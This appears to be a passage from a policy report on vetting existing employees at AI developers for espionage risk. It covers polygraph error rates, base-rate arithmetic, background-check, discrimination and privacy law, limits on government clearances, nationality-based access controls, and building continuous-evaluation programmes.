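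Following up 482 flags at four days each would take a dozen investigators 32 weeks. The harm to the people flagged could last longer. According to an official review of FBI security cited by the National Research Council, the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers were in practice suspended, some for years, and the effect on morale was devastating.

Agencies can avoid this by choosing a lenient setting, and several apparently have. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department tests, about 3 per cent of people reacted significantly or volunteered something of substance. The council's panel concluded that most serious spies would pass a programme like that. It thought Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow over two decades, would probably have passed three tests in 15 years. It also found that officials widely believed passing a test "cleared" a person, and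 it considered that belief dangerous.

The same arithmetic applies to any method of similar accuracy. A vendor's insider-risk score with 84 per cent accuracy on honest people would also flag 480 of them. Nobody has measured the equivalent rates for a background investigation, so the 80 and 16 per cent figures here are only illustrations.

### Newer evidence on polygraphs

Research since 2003 has made the polygraph look somewhat better, though mainly for forensic testing rather than staff vetting. In *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, Honts, Thurber and Handler pooled 138 datasets on the most common forensic test. They found a strong relationship between the test's results and the truth, with an effect size of 0.69, and found that the test provided more information than people get from judging unaided whether someone is lying. The test also performed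 better when the people taking it were more motivated to pass. One of the three researchers worked at Converus, which sells lie-detection technology. Critics reply that polygraph supporters misrepresent the 2003 study when they cite it as evidence of 90 per cent accuracy.

Most of this argument concerns tests about a specific event, such as a theft. In screening, the examiner has to ask vague questions, such as whether a person has ever passed secrets to an outsider, and honest people may not be sure of the answer. In *The Polygraph*, from CREST, a British centre for security research, a speaker complains that examiners often don't make clear how much accuracy depends on the type of test.

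A 2026 experiment tested whether people recognised details that only a guilty person should know. Ashcroft (2026), whose firm sells polygraph examinations, reports in *Does Eye Tracking Really Outperform the Polygraph?* that a polygraph version classified 30 of 34 people correctly and an eye-tracking version 37 of 39, a difference that was not statistically significant. Such a test might help after a theft, when investigators know which file the thief copied, but routine re-vetting has no such detail to test.

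The dispute has limited bearing on screening. The American Polygraph Association's own 2011 survey put the accuracy of tests covering several issues, the kind used in screening, at about 85 per cent. If the tests were equally accurate for liars and honest people, the developer with three agents would still flag about 450 innocent staff, and only about one in 180 of the people flagged would be an agent.

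### Adding a second check

To reduce false flags, the company could check the flagged people again by another method. Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. It would flag 80 per cent of the 2.4 agents and 16 per cent of the 480 innocent people, leaving about 1.9 agents and 77 others. One flag in 41 would now be right. But the company would catch fewer agents than with one check, because either check could miss an agent.

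The company could instead flag anyone who fails either check. That catches more agents, but it sweeps in far more honest people.

| Method, with 3 agents among 3,000 staff | Agents flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, sensitive setting | 2.4 | 480 | 1 in 200 |
| One check, strict setting | 0.6 | 12 | 1 in 20 |
| Two independent checks, fails both | 1.9 | 77 | 1 in 41 |
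| Two independent checks, fails either | 2.9 | 882 | 1 in 300 |
| Two checks with identical mistakes | 2.4 | 480 | 1 in 200 |

An agent is five times as likely as an honest person to fail one of these checks (80 per cent against 16), so each failure multiplies the odds that someone is an agent by five. Those odds start at 1 to 999, rise to 5 to 999 after one failure and reach 25 to 999 after two. A person would have to fail five independent checks before she was more likely than not to be an agent, and only a third of agents would fail all five.

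The last row of the table is the most worrying. The National Research Council warns that a second check adds less when the two are not independent, and adds nothing if both make exactly the same mistakes. A reviewer may flag an engineer with family in Iran for her foreign ties, and an interviewer who has read the review may then flag her again, so that one finding is counted twice. An agent with a good cover story can likewise satisfy both the form and the interview, because both depend on what he chooses to tell.

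Prime's four reviews used much the same method, so whatever defeated one could defeat the next. If each review had independently had a 50% chance of exposing him, he would have had only a one in 16 chance of passing all four.

To get an independent check, the company needs evidence from a different source and a reviewer who hasn't seen the first result. File-transfer logs complement an interview well, unless the subject administers the logs. The council's panel found no serious research on combining methods for security screening, so a company can't assume that six checks together are much better than the best two of them.

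The most useful second source is a lead from outside, which is how investigators eventually found Montes, Chin and Rocha. Suppose the FBI tells the developer that an unnamed agent on its staff met a foreign officer in Vienna in March 2024. If the company has everyone's travel history, it might narrow 3,000 people to ten. If it then applied the same mediocre check to those ten, a flag would be right more than a third of the time. So an investigation that finds nothing in 2026 may still help identify an agent later, if the company keeps the file and can search it.

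### Which findings justify restricting access

An adjudicator should ask how often the same finding would turn up for honest employees. Foreign relatives are common among honest staff, so having them barely changes the odds that an employee is dishonest. A false name is much stronger evidence, because very few honest people work under one. The middle column below is a judgement, since nobody has good figures for AI developers.

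| Finding | Among honest staff | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign relatives, frequent travel, past therapy | Common | No restriction; ask about a tie only if someone could use it as leverage |
| A risk score or failed polygraph, with nothing else | Common | More questions, from someone who hasn't seen the score |
| A forgotten trip or wrong employment date | Common | Let her correct it |
| Heavy debt or an unexplained payment | Occasional | Ask for documents; require a second person's approval meanwhile if she handles weights or permissions |
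| A proven lie about a foreign contact, employer or payment, kept up after a chance to correct it | Rare | Remove sensitive access while the inquiry continues |
| A false identity, secret work for a foreign state or rival, or unauthorised copying of protected files | Very rare | Suspend all sensitive access that day and preserve the evidence |

Restricting someone's access requires less proof than accusing them. Because a custodian of the weights can do so much harm, a 5 per cent chance that she is an agent would justify two-person control for a few weeks, but would be far too low to justify dismissing her. The starting odds also differ by role. If one custodian in 100 were an agent, a single flag from the check above would be right about one time in 21, compared with one in 200 across the whole company. The company can therefore act on weaker evidence in the top tier, as long as the action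 is temporary and the adjudicator records the reason.

If the investigation proves that an employee lied, the company doesn't have to decide whether she is an agent. She may have hidden a second job out of greed or a boyfriend out of embarrassment, but the company can no longer rely on her account of herself, and most of the investigation depended on that account.

If the investigation of a custodian finds nothing, she can keep the access her job requires, but the company should keep applying its other safeguards to her, including two-person control.

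## What a private developer may check, and what government can add

A company can copy the government's form and interview questions, but not its legal powers. In the United States, a private employer needs an employee's written permission for some checks, has to show her the results of other checks, and can rarely ask her to take a polygraph test. It also can't treat her more harshly because of where she was born. Most of these rules cover existing staff as well as applicants, and a few protect existing staff more.

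### Background reports

Most employers buy background checks from outside firms, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a federal law, applies when they do. The act covers reports on criminal records, past jobs and reputation as well as credit. It applies to decisions about keeping, promoting or reassigning someone, so it also covers checks on existing staff.

The company must tell an employee in a separate document that it may obtain a background report on her, and she must agree in writing. Before it dismisses her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights, so that she can point out mistakes. It probably must do the same before removing her access to the model weights because of the report, if losing access would harm her job.

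Most leading US developers have their headquarters in California, where a state law, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA), also applies. Under the federal act, the engineer gets a copy of the report only if the company plans to act against her. But under ICRAA, she can tick a box on the form to receive the report within three business days of the company getting it, even if it is entirely favourable. The notice must also name the outside firm and describe the inquiry, so a general permission she signed on her first day is unlikely to be enough.

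An employer that violates ICRAA, California's background-check law, can owe each person at least $10,000, and one of the leading cases involved late vetting. In 2007 First Student, a school-bus company, took over another operator and ordered background checks on the drivers it had inherited. Eileen Connor and about 1,200 other employees sued. At $10,000 each, their claims would total about $12 million. Connor argued that the company had never obtained the written permission ICRAA requires, and in 2018 the California Supreme Court ruled that the act applied and let her case go ahead.

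ICRAA's notice and copy rules don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the employee of wrongdoing. The FCRA has a similar exception, but an employer that then acts against the employee must give her a summary of the report. An insider-risk investigator looking into an unusual download can therefore order a report without telling the employee. These exceptions don't cover a vetting officer checking a list of 3,000 employees, and a court is unlikely to believe an employer that claims to suspect them all.

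### Credit, convictions and health

California lets employers use credit reports only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets. That category would cover an engineer who looks after the model weights but probably not an events planner. The rule is easy to follow if a company has sorted its roles into access tiers, but it is an obstacle to checking everyone's credit history.

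California gives existing staff an unusual protection when employers check criminal records. Since 2023, the state's regulations have treated an employee as an applicant if a change of policy leads her employer to review her criminal history, and introducing vetting late is such a change. The employer has to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what it has to do with her job. It must then give her at least five business days to respond before it makes a final decision.

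The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts health questions more for existing staff than for new hires. After making a job offer, an employer may ask health questions if it asks everyone entering that kind of job. Once the person has started work, the questions must be related to her job and necessary for the business. The government's SF-86 form asks about some mental-health conditions and treatment, and a developer that adapts it for existing staff should remove those questions unless it can justify each one for a particular role.

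Staff may also argue that the whole inquiry is too intrusive. Contract staff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory argued this about questions on drug treatment and open-ended letters to their references, and the Supreme Court ruled against them in 2011. But they were suing the federal government under the US Constitution, which doesn't bind private companies. California's constitutional right to privacy also applies to private employers, and courts weigh the intrusion against the employer's reasons for it. A company will find it easier to justify detailed questions for 40 custodians of the weights than for its whole staff.

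### Polygraphs

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie-detector test. It also covers voice-stress analysers and similar devices, probably including newer eye-tracking tests.

One exemption that could matter to an AI developer lets an employer request a polygraph test while investigating a specific loss, and the act names industrial espionage and sabotage among its examples. The employee must have had access to what was lost, and the employer must reasonably suspect her in particular and explain why in writing at least 48 hours before the test. It can't dismiss her for failing or refusing the test unless it has other evidence. So the exemption might help after somebody copies the weights, but it doesn't cover routine re-vetting.

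A second exemption lets the federal government give polygraph tests to the staff of certain defence and intelligence contractors for counterintelligence purposes. The government has to run the tests itself, so a defence contract doesn't let a developer polygraph its own staff.

The table shows how a specific suspicion changes the main rules for a California employee.

| Check | Routine re-vetting | Specific suspicion of the employee |
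|---|---|---|
| Report from an outside firm | Notice, written permission and a copy on request | No advance notice; a summary if the company acts against her |
| The company's own interviews | Neither reporting act applies, but privacy and discrimination law do | Same |
| Court files and other public records the company finds itself | She gets a copy, usually within seven days, unless she waives it | The company can wait until the inquiry ends |
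| Credit report | Only for certain jobs, with notice and permission | Same |
| Polygraph | Banned | The company may request one after a specific loss, but can't require it |
| Health questions | Only if job-related and necessary | Same |

The second row shows a legal reason for developers to employ their own investigators, as the biggest ones are now doing. An interview by a staff member requires far less paperwork than the same interview by a hired investigator. It also gives the employee fewer rights, so a company that moves the work in-house should decide for itself what to tell employees.

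### National origin and citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by national origin in hiring, firing and the terms of employment. A company that asked only its Chinese-born engineers for bank statements would almost certainly violate it. Everyone in the same access tier should therefore get the same form and checks, and follow-up questions should depend on their answers.

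The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Title VII bans discrimination by citizenship only if it serves as a cover for discrimination by national origin or has that effect. An immigration law bars most employers from hiring or firing by citizenship, but it protects only citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. So an engineer on a temporary work visa has to rely on Title VII or on a civil-rights law of 1866, which many courts apply to discrimination against non-citizens.

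Companies get this wrong even when they are trying to obey a security rule. General Motors asked permanent residents for foreign passports as part of its export-control checks, and in 2023 it paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department complaint about the checks. Export law treats permanent residents as US persons, so they needed no licence.

Title VII has a national-security exception, but AI developers can rarely use it. It applies only when a job or access to premises is subject to a federal security programme based on a statute or an executive order, and the person hasn't met that programme's requirement. A developer's own vetting standard doesn't qualify. Advice from a government agency under a voluntary partnership probably wouldn't either, because advice isn't a requirement.

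### Staff in Britain and the European Union

Several US developers have staff in London and in EU cities. Employers there can't rely on written permission in the same way, because regulators doubt that employees are free to refuse. Under data-protection law, the company needs another legal ground, usually its legitimate interests, and must show that each check is proportionate to the job. It should assess the risks of intrusive checks in writing before it starts them. EU employers can use criminal records only where the law allows it, and in Germany an elected works council must normally agree to a staff questionnaire.

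The employee can ask for the information the company holds about her. In Britain, the company may withhold parts that would hinder the detection of crime if she saw them, but it has to justify doing so.

British law is stricter on discrimination by nationality, which it treats as race discrimination, but more flexible on national security. The Equality Act 2010 allows proportionate action to safeguard national security and, unlike Title VII, doesn't tie this to an official security programme.

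A developer therefore can't run the same vetting programme everywhere, even though staff in Munich and San Francisco may have access to the same model weights. Where the law prevents the checks a role needs, the company should limit that role's access rather than treat a weaker check as equivalent.

### Should the employee see the report?

Just Security treats ICRAA as an obstacle to security checks. The law's most forceful critic, Tom Lyons, asked Congress to override it in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps US companies and universities counter economic espionage. He wants technology companies to have federal authority to check employees for "foreign ownership, control, or influence", a phrase the government normally applies to companies.

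Lyons objects mainly to having to give candidates a copy of the assessment. He argues that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate", and that the law in effect prevents companies from making such assessments at all. A spy who reads his own assessment learns what investigators know, may guess who talked to them, and can adjust his story.

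Lyons talks about candidates, but his argument is stronger for existing staff, because a candidate who sees a damaging report has no access yet. Suppose a routine report on an employee finds undeclared payments from a Chinese university. He may read about them three business days after the company does, while he can still open the training code. To be safe, the company would have to restrict his access before it knew whether the payments were innocent.

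Employees' first argument for seeing their reports is that vetting can go wrong. Under Truman's loyalty programme, the FBI investigated 44 people it had mistaken for others with the same name. A modern search of foreign records could easily lead to the same mistake about an engineer with a common Chinese surname, and she is the person best placed to notice it. If only one flag in 200 is right, as in the earlier polygraph example, withholding all 200 reports hides the suspicion from one agent but also from 199 innocent people, some of whom could have cleared the matter up in an afternoon.

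The complete secrecy that Lyons wants for companies would give them more freedom than the government agencies they were imitating. A 1995 executive order requires an agency that refuses or revokes a clearance to explain why in writing, in as much detail as national security allows, and lets the person reply and appeal. The FCRA lets federal agencies delay or limit what they disclose during some national-security investigations, but only after the agency's head finds in writing that normal disclosure would cause a specific harm, such as the destruction of evidence.

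ICRAA also restricts companies less than Lyons suggests. It requires a company to notify the employee, get her permission and give her a copy of the report, but it doesn't forbid questions about foreign ties, and its main requirements stop applying once the company has a real suspicion. The remaining problem is fairly narrow and concerns the first report that turns an ordinary employee into a suspect. Just Security proposes a narrow override that would suspend procedural requirements for defined sensitive AI roles and leave other employees' protections alone. I would go narrower still and let a company delay the copy for a fixed period, as long as it tells the employee the substance of the report before making any final decision against her.

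Lyons also wants the government to designate foreign organisations that engage in economic espionage, including some programmes that recruit scientists, and to make it a crime to knowingly take money from them. A researcher whom a foreign state had pressured into taking part could report it and receive protection. This proposal might help vetting more than secrecy would. Lyons says a company currently has no way to know if a new employee draws a second salary from a programme tied to the Chinese military. With a public list, the company could ask about specific organisations, and an honest employee would know what to declare. The list's value would depend on how carefully the government chose the names, since many scientists join such programmes without knowing who is behind them.

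### Why a company can't just obtain clearances

Developers can't leave all their vetting to the government by having their staff cleared, though some would like to. A company first needs a facility clearance, and it can't apply for one itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, on the grounds that the company needs classified information for a particular piece of work. The company can then put forward only the employees who need that information, and it must keep their number to a minimum.

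Work on model weights doesn't normally justify a clearance, because classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, and a private company's weights usually don't qualify. An engineer could have sole charge of the weights and still have no grounds for a clearance, while a colleague who writes reports for a defence customer gets one. Non-citizens are generally ineligible, though agencies grant them a limited form of access in rare cases.

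An employee's clearance also gives her employer less information than it might expect. The company learns that she is eligible but can't read her file. If it receives a lead that an agent visited Vienna in March 2024, it can't check the government's records of her travel to see whether she was there.

Gekker and colleagues suggest two ways round the problem. The government could extend the clearance process to AI researchers in sensitive roles, or it could run selected parts of it, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. The second looks much more practical because the government would not have to treat the weights as classified and could limit the check to a few dozen people at each developer.

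Government involvement would add some things that a developer can't buy. Agencies can search criminal and intelligence records that are closed to companies. Lying on an SF-86 is a federal crime, whereas someone who lies on a company's imitation of it mostly risks her job. But an intelligence check can find only people an agency already has information about, and MI5's checks missed Klaus Fuchs.

Both ideas would probably need new legislation. Gekker and colleagues want Congress to specify which companies must comply, how the government would enforce the rules, and how it would protect the commercial secrets it received. They cite section 1627, proposed for the 2026 defence bill, as an example of how a law could set insider-threat and workforce requirements. It would apply to companies that supply AI to the Defense Department, so a developer could avoid it by turning down those contracts.

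### What Washington has offered

The US government has come closest to offering help with vetting in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. Section 4(c) gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", among other activities such as sharing threat intelligence and testing the companies' defences.

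The section requires little of agencies. They have to develop partnerships, but they can do so without vetting anyone. The work depends on available funds, and a company that gets no help can't sue for it. The section doesn't mention existing staff or say which checks an agency would run. It also omits the FBI, the lead agency for catching spies inside the United States, although the FBI's director is among the memorandum's addressees.

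The 120 days ended on October 3. No agency appears to have announced any vetting help since, though one could have started quietly. The NSA is discreet about its other work with developers. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme, and that its deputy director did not say which companies take part. For now, a developer should plan to do its own vetting without relying on federal help.

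Just Security suggests that, if the government does help, it could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about someone's access. This would solve Lyons's problem, because the company would have no secret assessment to disclose. But it would leave the engineer worse off than a government employee if the government recommended against her access without giving a reason and she had nobody to appeal to. The company couldn't weigh the evidence either, so few managers would overrule the government. To be acceptable, the arrangement would need to give her at least a general reason and a way to appeal within the agency.

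The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), notes that the partnerships are voluntary and that NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's AI policy. This may give staff another reason to distrust the arrangement. An engineer on a visa, for example, might reasonably ask who else in the government would see her list of foreign contacts. The company should have a written answer before it sends anything.

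The bills now before Congress mostly concern models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three main ones (the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act) all propose a new regulator that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, so an override of ICRAA would probably need separate legislation.

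A narrower bill, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, is more relevant to staff vetting. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* reports that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced it to make the NSA issue guidance against theft, sabotage and espionage. PYMNTS reports that the guidance would cover insider threats and counterintelligence measures. Good guidance would help developers, particularly smaller ones, but it wouldn't give them access to government databases or change what they can lawfully ask.

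### Nationality or conduct

A week after NSPM-11 offered companies help with vetting, the Commerce Department restricted foreign persons' access to two Anthropic models without vetting anyone. Its June 12 letter applied worldwide and led Anthropic to cut off its own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls after two weeks of negotiation, but only for those two models, so it could still restrict another model in the same way.

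The letter relied on a long-standing principle in export law, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. It applied to every foreign person, regardless of their conduct or contacts. Just Security cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US developers from frontier models altogether, and that the industry's objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June.

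Excluding staff by nationality is quick and needs no investigators, but it would remove many honest people in a field where most leading US-based researchers were born or educated abroad. Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, of whom 900 are foreign persons, and that one in 500 of the foreign persons is an agent, compared with one in 2,000 of everyone else. These rates are invented, and they assume that foreign staff are four times as likely to be agents. Excluding all 900 would remove about two agents and 898 innocent people. There would still be a 65 per cent chance of at least one agent among the remaining 2,100, and a foreign intelligence service would then have a strong reason to recruit from that group.

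Just Security recommends technology control plans instead. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have used them for decades to manage foreign employees' access to controlled technology. A plan sets out who may access which technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects it to cover screening, training, physical and information security, management's commitment and the company's checks on itself.

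The article takes its screening test from US arms-export rules, under which nationality alone doesn't bar someone from access. The company checks for substantive contacts with countries of concern, such as regular travel there, continuing dealings with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. As written, the rule is mainly for foreign companies that receive American defence technology. A US developer can use the same test, but an employee who passes it may still need a licence.

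The recording case at OpenAI suggests what the test might find. According to AsiaOne, the accused engineer was in touch with a Saudi royal who wanted to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia. A nationality rule would have excluded him along with every other Saudi engineer. Under a contacts rule, the company would have asked him about the job offer, and would have asked an American colleague with the same offer too. This works only if the person answers truthfully or the company has another way to find out.

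A control plan doesn't remove every restriction based on nationality. Some licence exceptions cover people from partner countries, but none like them covers Chinese nationals. Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé. For military technical data, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore accepts that developers may have to keep some employees out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, but would not bar them from working with models in general.

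The contacts test can also turn back into exclusion by nationality. An engineer whose parents live in Shanghai will travel there regularly and stay in contact with Chinese nationals, and a cautious reviewer who counts both against her will refuse nearly everyone in her position. Companies should ask whether a tie gives somebody leverage over her or a reason to expect her help, which a yearly visit to her parents doesn't establish. They should also compare how often people with family in China lose access with how often others in the same tier lose it. If nearly everyone in the first group loses access, the company is still excluding people by nationality.

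## Continuous evaluation after the first investigation

A custodian of the model weights who passes her investigation in 2026 may fall into debt or meet a recruiter in 2027. US agencies used to catch such changes by reinvestigating people every five to ten years. They have largely switched to continuous evaluation, now mostly called "continuous vetting", in which automated checks of the records about each person recur. An AI developer can copy part of this system, but for anyone with sensitive access, it would be a mistake to use it in place of the first investigation that existing staff never had.

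### Why agencies gave up the old timetable

Under the old timetable, if police arrested someone just after a reinvestigation and nobody reported it, the agency might not find out for years. Federal Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) describes an automated check that found a Defense Department employee's fugitive warrant for attempted murder and assault five and a half years before the next scheduled reinvestigation would have.

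Reinvestigations also occupied investigators whom agencies needed to vet new staff, and by 2018 the backlog was very large. That year the government launched Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that replaces most reinvestigations with continuous evaluation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most federal background investigations, stopped offering routine reinvestigations at the end of June 2026.

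DCSA estimates that it now spots problem behaviour three years sooner in high-risk positions and seven years sooner in moderate-risk ones, according to an early-2026 *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who run the reform. These estimates look a little generous. If problems arise at random times, a check every five years would find them after two and a half years on average, and a check every ten years would find them after five. The estimates could still be right, because many reinvestigations were running late, but DCSA is assessing its own programme.

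### How an alert becomes a decision

An agency enrols a person in continuous evaluation by entering her name, date of birth, Social Security number and similar details. Software compares these with various databases, and a match produces an alert. Someone then checks whether the alert concerns the right person and is serious enough to pursue. If so, an investigator asks her about it and gathers documents, and an adjudicator decides whether she keeps her access.

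The checks cover seven categories of data, according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*. Some come from the government's own databases and others from commercial suppliers, according to *Continuous Evaluation Records* (2024), a legal notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The last column gives the closest equivalent available to a private company.

| Category | Where US agencies get it | A company's nearest substitute |
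|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Government databases | Public sanctions lists |
| Foreign travel | Government databases | The employee's own reports, expense claims and login locations |
| Financial activity | Government databases, including suspicious transactions | None |
| Criminal activity | Law-enforcement databases and commercial court records | Commercial monitoring of court and jail records |
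| Credit | Credit bureaus | The same, for the roles where the law allows it |
| Public records | Commercial databases of lawsuits, tax matters and so on | The same |
| Eligibility | Government records of a person's clearance | None |

Companies mostly can't access the most useful sources. Government travel records can show that an employee who says she spent her holiday at home was abroad, and bank reports of suspicious transactions can reveal money that never appears on a credit report. The FBI's Rap Back service, which DCSA is extending to cleared contractors, matches new arrests to fingerprints on file. Commercial monitoring usually has to match names and dates of birth, so a company will get more alerts about the wrong person and must confirm them carefully.

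No database records a new boyfriend or a friendship with a foreign consul, so agencies still need to ask employees about them. Under a policy that DCSA (2026) announced in May, contractor staff in national security positions must submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. Agencies now carry out full reinvestigations in response to problems. The Energy Department, for example, starts one only when it can't resolve an alert or something an employee has reported, according to the minutes of an advisory committee on contractor security, NISPPAC (2026).

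### The federal system in 2026

Federal agencies have not yet enrolled all their staff in continuous evaluation, although RAND has said they have. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives the newest official figures, for April to June 2026. Agencies had enrolled 78 per cent of the people they eventually intend to cover. They had already enrolled staff in national security positions, but only 54 per cent of "public trust" staff, whose jobs could damage public confidence but not national security. They were supposed to have enrolled all public trust staff by September 2025. Agencies will start enrolling low-risk staff between July and September 2027, and aim to have enrolled everyone by September 2028.

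The confusion may come from statements like the one in the *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025), which announced "complete enrollment" of only the national security workforce. DCSA's director confirmed that even some enrolled people were not being continuously vetted, according to *Federal Workforce* (2025), a survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. At the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), about 62 per cent of enrolled staff were on an early version of the system with fewer data sources, according to slides shown to NISPPAC. An AI developer that says it "continuously monitors" its staff should be able to say which people it monitors and which records it checks.

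Alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025, according to GAO testimony to Congress (Czyz 2026, *Personnel Vetting*). Agencies were enrolling more people over the same period, so the increase doesn't mean that staff were behaving worse.

Continuous evaluation was partly meant to free up investigators, but its alerts have also added to their work. Between April and June 2026, the number of alert cases waiting for an investigator tripled from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). This helped push DCSA's total caseload above 152,000, from a low of 98,000 in January. The main report for the same quarter gives a total of 121,000, possibly because it counts different kinds of case.

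Delay also affects people who have done nothing wrong. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports a complaint from the defence contractor MANTECH that unresolved alerts have stopped some employees from moving to new positions. In the DHS slides, the average time to decide an alert ranged from about 15 days in one part of the department to 71 in another, although 93 per cent of the alerts were low-risk. A company should set a deadline for deciding low-risk alerts and let the person carry on as normal in the meantime.

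The National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), the computer system meant to run all this, is years late. The Defense Department began developing it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It now hopes to complete development in fiscal 2027, but GAO does not consider the schedule reliable. According to Czyz, the department had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems by the end of fiscal 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. At a 2024 hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee, a senator called the programme's previous nine months "literally" a disaster. Agencies have meanwhile enrolled millions of people using the older systems, so a developer needn't wait for a perfect platform. It can keep track of a few hundred people with sensitive access using a well-protected database and a calendar.

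The company does need to protect that database. The government began building NBIS after hackers stole vetting files on more than 22 million people in 2015. A list of which engineers have debts, affairs or frightened relatives abroad would be as useful to a foreign intelligence service as to the company's investigators.

### How far to trust the official numbers

GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics that seven agencies were supposed to supply for oversight of the clearance process. It found that 39 per cent were inaccurate and another 24 per cent incomplete. Of the 42 statistics on how long the process takes, 36 were inaccurate.

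DCSA was supposed to drop the slowest 10 per cent of cases and average the rest. Most of the timing errors arose because it also dropped the slowest 10 per cent at each stage, which made every stage look faster than it was. These figures went into public progress reports from 2020 to 2024. GAO could only compare the agencies' summaries with their own case files, so it would have missed any mistakes in the files.

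The enrolment and alert figures above are best read as approximate, even though the seven agencies were not a random sample and DCSA says it has since corrected its method. Jamison reports that DHS handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter, but the counts in the department's March slides add up to about 15,000. The higher figure is probably a mistake or a count of something else, because DHS had enrolled about 337,000 people and the figure would mean more than one alert per person in three months.

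A company can avoid the worst of this by reporting every case, including the slow ones. A director ought to ask about the slow cases in particular, such as one that has been open for five months.

### What the alerts reveal about agents

An alert for an arrest, a debt or an unreported trip shows that an employee may be vulnerable or careless, but it is weak evidence that she is working for an outside party. Continuous evaluation is therefore much better at preventing recruitment than at finding people whom an outside party has already recruited. If the company learns that an engineer is about to lose his house, for example, it can help him before an outside party offers to.

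An employee whom an intelligence service recruited early and handles competently may never trigger an alert, because he pays his bills, obeys the law and reports foreign travel in advance.

The council's early-2026 report gives an average of 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people each quarter, or about 4.5 a year. At that rate, a patient agent who sets off record alerts as often as his colleagues would have roughly a 20% chance of triggering one in five years. The alert would probably concern something like an unpaid tax bill, and the investigator would close the case once the agent paid.

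The successes that officials have publicised are not espionage cases. One was the fugitive warrant. In another, reported in Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*, an alert exposed a clearance holder's ties to known or suspected terrorists eight years before his next reinvestigation.

Two well-known cases since then began in other ways. Jack Teixeira, a US airman with a top-secret clearance, posted classified documents online until the FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the leak had become news. He wasn't a foreign agent. An Air Force investigation found that people in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need, and that some deliberately didn't report all they knew. Nathan Laatsch worked with the insider-threat division of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Prosecutors charged him in 2025 with trying to give secrets to a friendly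 foreign government, and the FBI's investigation started with a tip. Someone in his position could know a lot about what the monitors look for, which is another reason for a developer to watch its own security staff.

### What a company can build

A developer can't buy the federal system, but it can assemble something useful from five parts.

The cheapest form of continuous evaluation is criminal-record monitoring, in which a commercial supplier checks court and jail records and tells the company about new arrests or charges. The company needs each person's permission, under the rules described earlier. It should treat an arrest only as a reason to ask questions, because many arrests don't lead to a conviction.

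Reports of foreign travel and contacts have to come from the staff themselves. A rule covering every foreign contact would be unworkable at an AI laboratory, because an engineer may talk to 30 foreign researchers in one day at a conference. It makes more sense to ask staff to report close, continuing ties to foreign officials and any foreign contact who offers money or a job, presses for details of unpublished work, or wants to keep the relationship quiet. Self-reports also make the record checks more informative, because an arrest is much weaker evidence against an employee who reported it the next morning than against one who hid it. A defence official quoted by Joint Base San Antonio said that her agency would rather know about an incident before an alert arrives.

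By logging activity on sensitive systems, a developer may do better than the government's record checks, because logs can show what people do with their access. Useful events to log include large file transfers, changes to permissions and unusual questions to unreleased models. Many monitoring tools learn each person's normal behaviour and flag departures from it, which creates a particular difficulty with existing staff. If an early recruit has been copying files every Thursday for two years, the tool will treat this as normal for him. The company should therefore compare him with other people in the same job and with what the job requires, as well as with his own past.

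Managers notice things that leave no record, such as a sudden interest in another team's work. The Teixeira case suggests that people often find it easier to notice such things than to report them. A manager who thinks she will lose a good engineer by reporting a concern will keep quiet, so the company needs a contact who can take a vague worry and deal with it discreetly. The company should ask managers only about conduct and access, because if it asks whether anyone seems disloyal, they will name foreigners and people who are socially awkward.

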